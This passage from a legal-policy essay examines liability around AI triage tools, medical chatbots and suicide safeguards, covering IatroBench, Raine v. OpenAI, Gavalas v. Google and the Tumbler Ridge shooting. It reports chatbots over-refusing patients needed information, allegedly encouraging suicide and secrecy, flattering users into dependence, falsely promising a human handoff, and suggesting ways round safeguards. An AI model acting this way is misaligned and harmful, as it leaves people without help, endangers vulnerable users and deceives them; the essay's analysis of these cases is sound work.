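| Emergencies missed | 10 | 40 |
| Other people sent to hospital | 2,940 | 490 |
| Share of those sent who have an emergency | 6% | 25% |

The low threshold catches 30 more emergencies but causes 2,450 more unnecessary visits, about 82 for each extra emergency caught. That tradeoff is probably worthwhile for heart attacks but not for sprained ankles. Whether it is worthwhile also depends on how crowded the hospital is.

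A company that thinks only about lawsuits will prefer the low threshold. The 10 people the tool misses may sue, whereas someone who spends an evening in a waiting room unnecessarily has little to sue for. The extra visits burden the people who make them and the sicker patients who wait behind them.

American doctors face similar incentives. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), a study of medical chatbots, cites a 2005 survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, in which 93% said they practised defensive medicine, for example by ordering tests to protect themselves from being sued. Researchers later put the national cost of defensive medicine at $45.6 billion a year in 2008 dollars, though they rated the quality of the evidence for that figure as low.

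A hospital can learn little about how a tool makes this trade from a single accuracy figure. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models gave the right level of urgency 89% of the time. But 25 of the 50 test cases were emergencies, so a tool that sent everyone to hospital at once would have scored 50% and missed no emergencies. Human triage is also imperfect. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, which covered about 1,500 children, nurses chose the same level as the doctors in 53% of cases, ChatGPT 4o in 76% and Grok 3 in 47%. The researchers treated the doctors' choices as correct, so the doctors' mistakes are not counted in these figures.

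### Doctors who overrule the software

When a doctor uses a tool and the patient comes to harm, jurors can compare what the doctor did with what the tool advised. Some legal scholars feared that this would discourage doctors from following good but unusual advice, because the law favours standard treatment.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on 2,000 American adults, of whom 1,356 remained after comprehension checks. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend a chemotherapy dose. The system recommended either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or an unusual 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment always harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, so a higher rating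 means less risk of liability.

In 2023, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans and 1,358 Germans (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

| AI's advice | Doctor's choice | US, 2020 | US, 2023 | Germany, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard dose | Gives standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
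| Standard dose | Gives unusual dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |
| Unusual dose | Gives unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose | Gives standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |

Participants judged doctors most harshly when the software recommended standard care and the doctor departed from it. When the software recommended an unusual dose, participants judged doctors about as harshly for rejecting the advice as for following it. The fear that jurors would punish doctors for following unusual advice therefore seems exaggerated.

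The table also shows that doctors who gave the standard dose scored worse if they had overruled a recorded warning from the software. In 2020, they scored 4.55, compared with 5.77 when the software had recommended that dose, although the treatment, the outcome and everything else were the same. By 2023 the gap had shrunk to 0.42 among Americans, perhaps because they had become more used to AI systems, though neither experiment tested why.

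German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, so Tacconelli and colleagues also asked 248 German hospital doctors. The doctors were more lenient than the public but, like the public, rated accepting standard advice as more reasonable (6.03) than rejecting it (5.31).

Tobia and colleagues point out that a hospital cannot use these experiments to decide whether to buy the software, because every doctor in them already had it.

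### Radiologists with and without AI

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in one of two cases. A radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain in one case and a cancer in the other. For comparison, some participants read nothing about AI. Others read that an AI system had either missed the problem too or found it.

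Some of the participants who read about AI also learned its error rate. If the AI had marked the scan clear, they learned that 1% of the scans it marks clear show a problem (its false omission rate). If it had flagged the scan, they learned that 50% of the scans it flags show no problem (its false discovery rate). AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the percentage of participants who sided with the patient.

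| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, error rate given | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, error rate given | 48.8% | 73.1% |

People see a radiologist who misses an abnormality as more liable if software had found it than if there had been no software. When the software misses it too, having the software makes no clear difference to perceived liability. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect".

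The figures also give a rough a1/a0 for a safety measure, which the blame experiments did not. It is 72.9 divided by 56.3, or about 1.3, for the brain bleed and about 1.2 for the cancer. Even on the pessimistic assumption that the software flagged every bleed the radiologist still missed, the radiologist would face fewer hostile jurors in total if the software prevented more than about 23% of the misses. For cancer, the threshold is about 17%. A good tool might well do that, so the penalty is probably not a strong reason to refuse one. But the juror figures are based on individual opinions formed after reading a short scenario, and real jurors hear from experts and argue with each other before they decide.

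Disclosing the software's error rates helped radiologists in every comparison, though by less in the cancer case. Knowing that half of all flags are false makes it more reasonable to overrule one. The low false omission rate may have helped by suggesting that the bleed was probably hard to see, since software that is wrong about only 1% of the scans it calls clear also missed it. The researchers themselves think that reminding people that software makes mistakes leads them to forgive human mistakes too.

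If only 5% of the flags from a hospital's software were false, disclosing that rate would probably make a radiologist who had overruled a flag look worse. To avoid blame, the radiologist's safest response would be to agree with every flag. With the tool in the experiment, that would mean treating or recalling about one healthy patient for every sick one, which is again over-triage.

Hospitals can reduce the penalty by having radiologists read scans twice. In a follow-up by members of the same team, nearly 300 mock jurors considered a missed brain bleed. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% blamed the radiologist who had read the scan once, but only 53% blamed one who had read it twice. A second reading takes time that the radiologist could spend on another patient, so that time counts toward c, the cost of the measure. It may also catch some bleeds that the first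 reading missed.

### Chatbots that patients ask first

Many people now consult a chatbot before or instead of speaking to a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had asked a chatbot about health in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to decide whether to see a doctor or other professional. People also ask more about their own symptoms in the evening and at night, when most doctors' offices are closed.

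OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions but under-triaged 52% of emergencies overall. For example, it told patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also over-triaged about 65% of the cases that patients could have managed at home. A different threshold would not fix both problems, because the tool was poor at telling the two groups apart. In borderline cases, it was also much more likely to change its advice, usually to something less urgent, if the patient said friends or relatives thought the symptoms were minor.

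The 52% figure depends heavily on the test format, which made the chatbot choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) describes a rerun of the four cases behind that figure. The under-triage rate was 17% with the original format and 50% with free-text answers. But all the free-text answers counted as under-triage advised the patient to see a doctor the same day, and 60% of all free-text answers told the patient to seek more urgent care depending on something they should check or report. A court would probably read such an answer as a whole, so "see a doctor today, but go to hospital now if you start vomiting" might be reasonable care even if a benchmark counts it as a failure.

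Other tests found fewer missed emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Nour and Weilnhammer, 2026) found that chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies, and that 97% of all their errors were toward too much urgency. The error rates alone cannot show whether this pattern reflects companies' fear of lawsuits or doctors' sensible view that a missed emergency is much worse than an unnecessary appointment.

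The errors were less one-sided for breathing problems. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 9.3% and Grok 4.1 13.3%. Over-triage was between 5% and 7% for all three. Under-triage was more common in high-risk cases, ranging from 8% for ChatGPT-5.5 to 22% for Grok 4.1.

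Gringras cites a randomised trial in which people who used chatbots for medical advice did no better than people who did not use them, although the models on their own identified 94.9% of the conditions. Testing a model on its own therefore shows how good its advice is but not how many people it helps.

### What models tell doctors but not patients

IatroBench is named after the medical term for harm caused by treatment. Gringras, a physician, wrote 60 cases in which the useful answer is likely to conflict with a model's safety training, and tested six models on them. The cases include 22 matched pairs, in which a patient asks for help in one version and a doctor asks about a similar patient in the other.

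In one pair, a patient has taken a high dose of the sedative alprazolam for three years and has ten days of pills left. The patient's psychiatrist has retired, a new one is six weeks away, and the family doctor will not prescribe the drug. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose in all five of its graded answers, but gave one all five times when a psychiatrist asked.

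Each answer received a score from 0 to 4 for leaving out important information. Across five models, answers to patients scored 0.38 points worse on average than answers to doctors. Gringras excluded a sixth model, GPT-5.2, because it returned blank answers to a third of the doctors' questions, apparently often after reaching a length limit. In the pairs he examined most closely, the models covered 69% of the steps that conflict with safety training when a patient asked and 82% when a doctor did. Coverage of other steps was almost the same for both.

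But the size of the gap depends on which model scores the answers. Claude Opus 4.6, the main scorer, rated its own gap at 0.65, while Gemini 3 Flash, an independent scorer, rated it at 0.06. Gemini's scores still gave an average gap of 0.22 across the five models, but this came mostly from Llama 4, which Gringras considers too weak to help doctors well either. The paired questions also differed in wording and in at least one clinical detail, so the models were not reacting only to the person's profession.

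It is also unclear whether safety training causes the gap. Gringras ranked the five models in advance by how much safety training he thought they had received. The ranking did not predict the size of the gap, but five models are too few to settle the question.

Claude's refusal in the alprazolam case is easier to defend than it looks from the scores. Claude warned the patient not to stop suddenly, listed danger signs and suggested several ways to get a temporary prescription. No guideline recommends a ten-day schedule, and Claude told the psychiatrist that ten days was not safe. A patient who had already tried every doctor within reach might still be better off with an imperfect schedule than with none, but there was no indication in the question that this patient had done so.

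### When caution might create liability

In his legal article, Gringras argues that AI companies can be liable for withholding medical information, even if they do it to avoid lawsuits. He calls this practice "defensive AI". His example is a woman who tells a chatbot about persistent headaches, worsening side vision and unexplained weight loss. These symptoms can indicate a pituitary tumour, and she needs an urgent scan. The chatbot says headaches are common, attributes hers to eye strain and suggests seeing a doctor if the symptoms continue, so she stops worrying and does nothing.

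He argues that the company had no duty to answer health questions, but that its choice to answer them was an undertaking under section 323. He thinks the careless answer increased her risk because her worry would otherwise have sent her to a doctor. He compares the chatbot to the Gimbel Brothers infirmary, where nobody could see that a woman needed an ambulance. He also thinks a disclaimer in the terms of service is no defence if the company markets the chatbot as a reliable source of medical help.

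One objection is that this would make every encyclopaedia and search engine liable for every medical fact it leaves out. Gringras replies that, as in *Bell v. Hutsell*, the duty extends only as far as the help given. A search engine returns links to other people's pages, whereas a chatbot writes a patient several paragraphs about her own symptoms. This distinction is reasonable and probably answers the objection for encyclopaedias, but it is less convincing for search engines that now put a written answer above their links.

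His reply also limits his argument. If liability depends on what the company undertook, it has undertaken very little when its chatbot says "I won't give you a schedule, and you need a doctor today." Under the Third Restatement's test, it has probably not increased the patient's risk either, because she knows her problem remains unsolved. The woman with the headaches has a much better claim because the chatbot reassured her. Her position is like Darnley's, except that the hospital already owed him a duty, and she would have to establish that the company owed her one.

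IatroBench therefore offers less support for the legal argument than Gringras suggests. His article describes the withholding as systematic and built in by design, but the study did not find that more safety training was associated with more withholding. The study's best-known example is a refusal with a warning, not false reassurance. A claimant would need evidence that the chatbot had played down a danger, which the tests of under-triage come closer to providing.

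If courts accepted the narrower argument, a company could reduce its risk by making its chatbot either more informative or more ready to refuse. Gringras hopes companies will make their chatbots more informative, and argues that full information with suitable context is both the ethical and the legally safest choice. But refusals are cheaper, and the law is better at discouraging false reassurance than at encouraging useful answers. Refusals would mostly harm people who have no doctor to turn to and who are unlikely to win a lawsuit over an answer they never received.

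Causation may be less of an obstacle than in cloud seeding. In some American states, a claimant need not prove that earlier treatment would have saved the patient. A Washington court, for example, allowed damages in 1983 when a missed diagnosis reduced a patient's chance of survival from 39% to 25%. Gringras points out that a chatbot leaves an exact record of what it told the patient, while disputes about doctors often depend on what each side remembers. In Darnley's case, neither receptionist could recall the conversation, so the judge had to rely on the account of the patient's friend.

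A California lawsuit may test some of this. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says it led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism (a blocked lung artery). Because he is suing over bad advice rather than withheld information, he does not need the more ambitious parts of Gringras's theory. He will still have to show that he would have gone to a doctor sooner without ChatGPT. The chat record could help his case if ChatGPT reassured him, or OpenAI's if he ignored a warning.

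## Chatbot safeguards against suicide

Chat records are also central to a series of lawsuits over suicides. By 1 December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits in California, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families blame ChatGPT for what it told their relatives, and some also cite OpenAI's safeguards as evidence against the company.

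### What the safeguards do

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes several safeguards. Since early 2023, the company has trained its models to refuse requests for self-harm instructions and to respond supportively. If someone expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT is supposed to direct them to professional help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States or Samaritans in the UK. Separate programs called classifiers check conversations for dangerous content. They can block a reply or put a *flag* on a conversation or account to mark that the system judges it dangerous.

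Newer safeguards alert another person. Since September 2025 parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's and receive a warning if the teenager shows signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a version that lets adults nominate a friend or relative. When a classifier detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person. Trained staff then review the case, ideally within an hour, and decide whether to send a short message that does not include the chat. In August 2025 OpenAI said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons.

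OpenAI admitted in the same month that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules. It is bad for safeguards to weaken this way, because someone who talks to a chatbot about suicide for hours is probably in more danger than someone who mentions it once. Classifiers had also let some replies through because they rated the content as less serious than it was.

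As with triage tools, making the classifiers more sensitive would cause more false alarms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users, or 150 in every 100,000, have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If a classifier caught 135 of those 150 and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag about 1,000 people by mistake, and only 12% of its flags would be right. A false alarm matters little if ChatGPT only shows a telephone number, but it matters more if a parent is told about a teenager's private conversation.

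### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), alleges that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discussed suicide methods with him in detail and offered to help him write a note. It also alleges that he wanted his family to find a sign of his plans so that somebody would stop him, and that ChatGPT urged him to keep it hidden.

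According to the complaint, OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 by April. Nobody stepped in, and no safeguard ended a conversation. The family argues that OpenAI therefore knew about the danger and chose not to act, although it already blocked requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics.

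The comparison with song lyrics shows that OpenAI could have ended the conversations, but not that doing so would have helped. Refusing a request for lyrics does the user little harm, but a suicidal person whose conversation suddenly ends may have nobody else to talk to. The family's argument is more persuasive as a case for involving a human, which OpenAI now tries to do through its alerts.

The 377 flags are also weaker evidence of OpenAI's knowledge than they may appear, because an automatic score doesn't show that an employee read the message. Adam's parents allege in their complaint that the system tracked him in real time, but they filed it before they could demand OpenAI's internal records. If their lawyers obtained any of the scores by running his messages through OpenAI's public moderation tool afterwards, those scores would show what the company could have detected, not what it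 knew. The last photograph he uploaded, which should have caused the most alarm, scored 0% for self-harm. That makes it harder to argue that OpenAI knew what was happening that night, but easier to argue that its safeguard was defective.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, as MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports. It also said he had told the chatbot that he had suicidal thoughts years before he first used it. This evidence may help OpenAI on causation, but the referrals could also hurt its defence because ChatGPT made each one in response to signs of danger. A jury could treat them as attempts to help or as repeated warnings that those attempts were not working.

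OpenAI's other defence is that Adam broke its terms of use. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* (Lawler, 2025) reports that these terms require teenagers to have a parent's consent and forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI also says that he got round its protective measures. The rule against suicidal use is a weak defence, because OpenAI built crisis messages in the expectation that suicidal people would use the product. The claim that he deliberately disguised his intentions is stronger, because a reasonable safeguard might then have missed them. But the family says that he often stated them openly.

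In October 2025 the family amended its complaint to allege intentional misconduct. *News Alert* (2025), a summary from the family's side, says that OpenAI's written guidelines originally required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024 OpenAI instead told it not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI left suicide off its list of fully prohibited content and told ChatGPT to take care in risky situations. The share of Adam's messages containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% in January to 17% in April.

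The timing does not show that the new rules caused the increase, because a teenager whose illness was getting worse might have written the same messages anyway. The first change also may not have weakened the safeguard, because a reply of "I can't answer that" protects a company from giving bad advice but does little for a person in crisis, much like the medical refusals in IatroBench. The family's case is stronger if OpenAI kept ChatGPT talking to increase engagement, as they allege, without making sure it could hold such a conversation safely.

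The case has moved slowly. In February 2026 a judge coordinated 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge could take over. At a July hearing, lawyers for the families expected the number of lawsuits to grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). Four more private lawsuits followed in October, on the day eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. The San Francisco cases were still pending on 1 December, so the account in the Raines' complaint remains an allegation.

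### What would be left without the safeguards

Most of the serious allegations against OpenAI do not depend on its having tried to prevent suicides, which suggests that the law is not punishing the company for trying. If it were, OpenAI would be better off in court had it not tried. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) describes *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, a case about a 23-year-old man, which is the source of the table's last row.

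| Allegation | Possible if ChatGPT had no safeguards? |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT gave harmful information and encouragement | Yes |
| Its memory and flattery made the user dependent on it | Yes |
| OpenAI did not warn families about dependence | Yes |
| OpenAI flagged messages and did not act | No |
| Crisis-line messages gave a false impression of safety | No |
| OpenAI weakened its earlier rules | No |
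| ChatGPT falsely said it was handing the user over to a human | No |

The first three allegations would be enough for a lawsuit, and they would be stronger against a chatbot that never refused anything. OpenAI is a source of the risk, so it cannot argue, like the police in *Tindall* who removed a warning sign from an icy road, that it did not create the danger. The claim that ChatGPT persuaded Adam to hide his plans also does not depend on ChatGPT having a safeguard. It resembles the claim that the Gimbel Brothers store cut a sick woman off from other help.

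The false handoff is different because the safeguard itself may have done harm. Someone who believes that a human is about to join the conversation may stop looking for one, just as the asthma patient in *Kent v Griffiths* stayed at home because the ambulance service said an ambulance was on its way. If the allegation is true, OpenAI should be liable, and it could easily have avoided the problem by not falsely promising that a human would join.

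Parents who turn on alerts may rely on them and check on their teenagers less often, just as Darryle Davis's mother stopped walking him to school once she had seen the crossing guard. The undertaking doctrine would then give the family a claim if OpenAI carelessly failed to send a warning. OpenAI can reduce this risk by telling parents plainly what the alerts might miss.

Liability for showing a crisis-line number is harder to justify, even if the user then receives a harmful reply, because the harm comes from the reply, which would be no less harmful without the number.

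### What a flag adds

*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026), an article about whether AI companies should have a duty to protect people from dangers they detect, uses *Gavalas v. Google* as an example. A father filed the case in March 2026 after the suicide of his 36-year-old son, Jonathan. The complaint alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini drew Jonathan into a romantic delusion and encouraged him to die so that they could be together. Google's system allegedly flagged his account 38 times in five weeks, but Google never restricted it. Law Commentary's *Google Sued Over Gemini AI Chatbot’s Alleged Role in Man’s Suicide* adds that, according to the court filings, his conversations never triggered human review.

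Google replied that Gemini had told Jonathan it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. OpenAI gave a similar reply in *Raine*. In both cases, the family could sue over what the chatbot said even if the company had never flagged anything.

Lior thinks that 38 flags, together with earlier cases of harm to chatbot users, could be enough to support a duty to protect someone like Jonathan. Google could have restricted his account or contacted the authorities. For adults with no obvious person to notify, she suggests asking users to name an emergency contact. OpenAI introduced a nearly identical optional feature less than three weeks after her article appeared.

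A company that makes a chatbot probably owes its users a duty of care whether or not it flags suicide risk, so flags matter more to the other parts of a negligence claim. They can help a family show that the danger to this particular user was foreseeable. American courts have often treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation, but that defence is weaker when the defendant could see the suicide coming. Under the Hand formula, which weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it would be expected to prevent, a company also has less of an excuse for not responding to a danger it has already paid to detect.

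Flags may matter most for punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish the defendant. The Raines are asking for them on the grounds that OpenAI acted with "conscious disregard" for the safety of users like Adam. A company can hardly disregard a danger consciously without knowing about it, so a careless company with no classifier might pay less than a careless company with a good one, even if their chatbots wrote the same replies.

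In the attribution-share model, a flag that nobody acts on removes none of the harm (m = 0), so any extra blame it brings makes it a loss for the company. The company can respond by acting on its flags or by not creating them. Lior notices this incentive to stop monitoring, but expects courts to reject "willful blindness" now that companies know such harms occur. Courts seem likely to do so when a company switches off a working classifier, but willful blindness would be harder to prove against a new company that had never built one.

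The penalty matters much less for safeguards that change what the chatbot does. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update made replies that break its self-harm rules 65% less frequent. If the harm fell by the same proportion and the update were free, OpenAI's share of the blame for each remaining death would have to rise to 2.9 times its previous level before the update stopped being worthwhile for the company. Nothing in the lawsuits suggests an increase of that size.

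### Whether a chatbot is a product

How much a good safeguard helps in court also depends on which rule of liability applies. The Raines rely on both negligence and strict product liability, which covers products but not services.

The leading decision so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case that a mother brought in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son. He had used Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. According to the National Law Review, the court treated the chatbot as a product for claims about specific features of its design. The court was deciding whether the case could go ahead, so it did not decide whether the design was defective or had caused the death. The company argued that its users had a free-speech right to receive what the chatbot wrote, but the judge declined to hold at that stage that the output was protected speech.

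Courts may never reach a final answer in that line of cases. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over harm to teenagers, and a settlement does not bind other courts. A California judge is also free to disagree with a federal judge in Florida. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" and argues that the Raines' claims fail under Section 230, an American law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. The Section 230 argument looks difficult to make about replies that ChatGPT wrote itself.

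The National Law Review says the service argument would be "dispositive" if a court accepted it. That might well end the product claims, but the Raines could still argue that OpenAI was careless.

The two rules also differ less than their names suggest. Under one of California's tests, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, which is close to judging whether the company took reasonable care. Under that test, OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's design helps far more suicidal people than it harms. To argue this well, it would need evidence of the deaths that its safeguards have prevented.

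### The missing count of averted deaths

OpenAI has published no such evidence. Its figures measure how often ChatGPT gives the reply the company wants. An automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide scored the October 2025 model 91% and the previous version 77%. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, the model Adam used, though they agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a further 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about self-harm.

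Better chatbot replies probably prevent some deaths, but nobody knows how many. GPT-4o's scores are a reason not to rely on single-question tests of those replies. According to the Raines' complaint, the model scored 100% on refusing self-harm instructions in single-question tests, but 73.5% in a later test that used several rounds of conversation. The later test may also have been harder in other ways, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop.

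The best-known estimate of deaths comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said that about 1,500 people a week might be talking to ChatGPT and then dying by suicide. He took the roughly 15,000 suicides in the world each week and assumed that a tenth of those people used ChatGPT, as about a tenth of the world did. This calculation would give the same number whether ChatGPT was preventing suicides, causing them or making no difference, although the *News Alert* calls his statement an admission.

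The estimate is still useful for judging what a flag can predict. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users. If 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal intent, that is about 1.35 million people a week. Even if all 1,500 deaths were in that group, about 1 in 900 of them would die that week. A company is therefore not obviously careless if it doesn't call for help after one such conversation. The more relevant group for *Raine* is people whose conversations produce hundreds of flags over several months, and their risk is probably much higher.

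The people whom the safeguards helped also don't appear in court. Someone who closed the app and rang a crisis line has no injury to sue over, and may never know what would have happened otherwise. OpenAI can't identify these people from its chat logs either, since a conversation may stop because the user found help, went to bed or died. Even if they came forward, a court deciding a negligence case would give them little weight, as it would the crashes that the walking club's mirror prevented.

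OpenAI could learn more by introducing a new safeguard in some places before others and comparing their numbers of calls to crisis lines or, with health authorities' help, deaths. But it would probably face the same anger New York faced over Homebase, especially if somebody died in a place that didn't have the safeguard yet.

### Laws that require a suicide protocol

Some legislatures now require companies to have safeguards. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, forbids companies to run a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing it from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and companies must publish its details. The law covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. These may well include ChatGPT, but the law excludes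 bots used only for purposes such as customer service.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. New York has required a similar protocol since November 2025, but leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

In the model, a mandate like this raises a0, the blame for doing nothing, as the *Kurt* ruling does for European states. A company without a protocol is now breaking the law, and a family can use the violation as evidence of carelessness. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that four of the first eight cases in the California proceeding already include claims that breaking a statute amounts to negligence. A company that omits a safeguard to avoid blame for an imperfect one therefore gains little.

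California's SB 243 requires chatbot companies to refer suicidal users to crisis services, but it does less to encourage safeguards beyond that minimum. The law leaves other legal duties in place, so a company that follows it can still be sued for negligence. Parental alerts and human review could prevent more deaths than a crisis-line message, but they also produce more evidence of what the company knew. A company worried about that evidence might do only what the law requires. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT gave Adam Raine that kind of referral more than 100 times before he died by suicide.

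From July 2027, companies will also have to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. These reports will not show how many people the referrals helped. A rise in referrals could mean that more users were in distress, or that the chatbot had become better at detecting distress.

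## The Tumbler Ridge shooting and threats an AI company had flagged

Unlike a suicidal user, people threatened in a conversation that a safeguard monitors may not know the conversation exists. OpenAI faces dozens of lawsuits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old, killed eight people there about eight months after the company banned her from ChatGPT.

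### From the flag to the lawsuits

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged Van Rootselaar's account. About a dozen employees read the flagged conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence, and some recommended contacting the Canadian police, according to The Next Web (2026). The company's leaders concluded that the conversations did not meet their threshold for doing so, which Lior describes as requiring evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police.

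Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five pupils and an educational assistant and shot herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) counted another 27 people wounded.

OpenAI admits that it flagged and banned the shooter's account, that it decided not to call the police, and that the shooter had a second account, which it says it discovered only after the shooting. In April 2026 Sam Altman wrote in a local newspaper that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police to the banned account. He did not concede that the law had required the company to do so, and OpenAI's lawyers deny that it did.

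The first lawsuit came in March, when the mother of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the shooter gravely injured, sued OpenAI in British Columbia (CBC News, *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*). Families of seven victims, including Gebala's, sued in California in April. Pupils, teachers and others who were at the school filed thirty more complaints on 2 September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman later that month.

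### What the plaintiffs allege

Most of the attention has gone to the fact that OpenAI did not call the police. The families allege that its Intelligence and Investigations team found the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The province's lawyers similarly wrote in its complaint that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

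The September plaintiffs also allege that the company's public relations side, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that the investigators report to Kwon himself and that it was "absolutely false" to say Lehane was involved. The Next Web's account supports the claim that employees disagreed, but it does not show why the leaders decided as they did. Their reason could matter a great deal for punitive damages, because keeping quiet to protect the company's image at the expense of people's lives would be worse than making an honest mistake by applying too high a threshold.

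The plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device she 3D-printed as "super cute" and later advised her on improving it. The magazine also reported that ChatGPT had suggested ways around its safeguards.

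These allegations may matter more than the telephone call OpenAI did not make. A company that only knows about a dangerous person is in much the same position as the childcare centres in *Bell*, which owed no duty to the baby their former nanny killed. OpenAI could make the same argument about a user it had banned. But if ChatGPT kept helping her through the second account, OpenAI's own product added to the danger, which makes the company a risk source.

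In its complaint, the province also calls the safeguards "inadequate and unenforced". The ban, for example, probably removed very little of the danger, because a determined user could get round it by opening another account. But that does not make it worse than no ban, and nothing suggests that it led anyone else to stop watching her, so a claim that the ban was an undertaking would be weak. The families' better argument is that a company that bans someone for planning violence should check whether that person has come back.

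### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in Canada. In September motions described in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026), the company said that the shooting raised questions about British Columbia's police, mental health treatment, firearms rules and schools, and that most of the witnesses and records were there. The province answers that OpenAI decided in the United States not to report the shooter.

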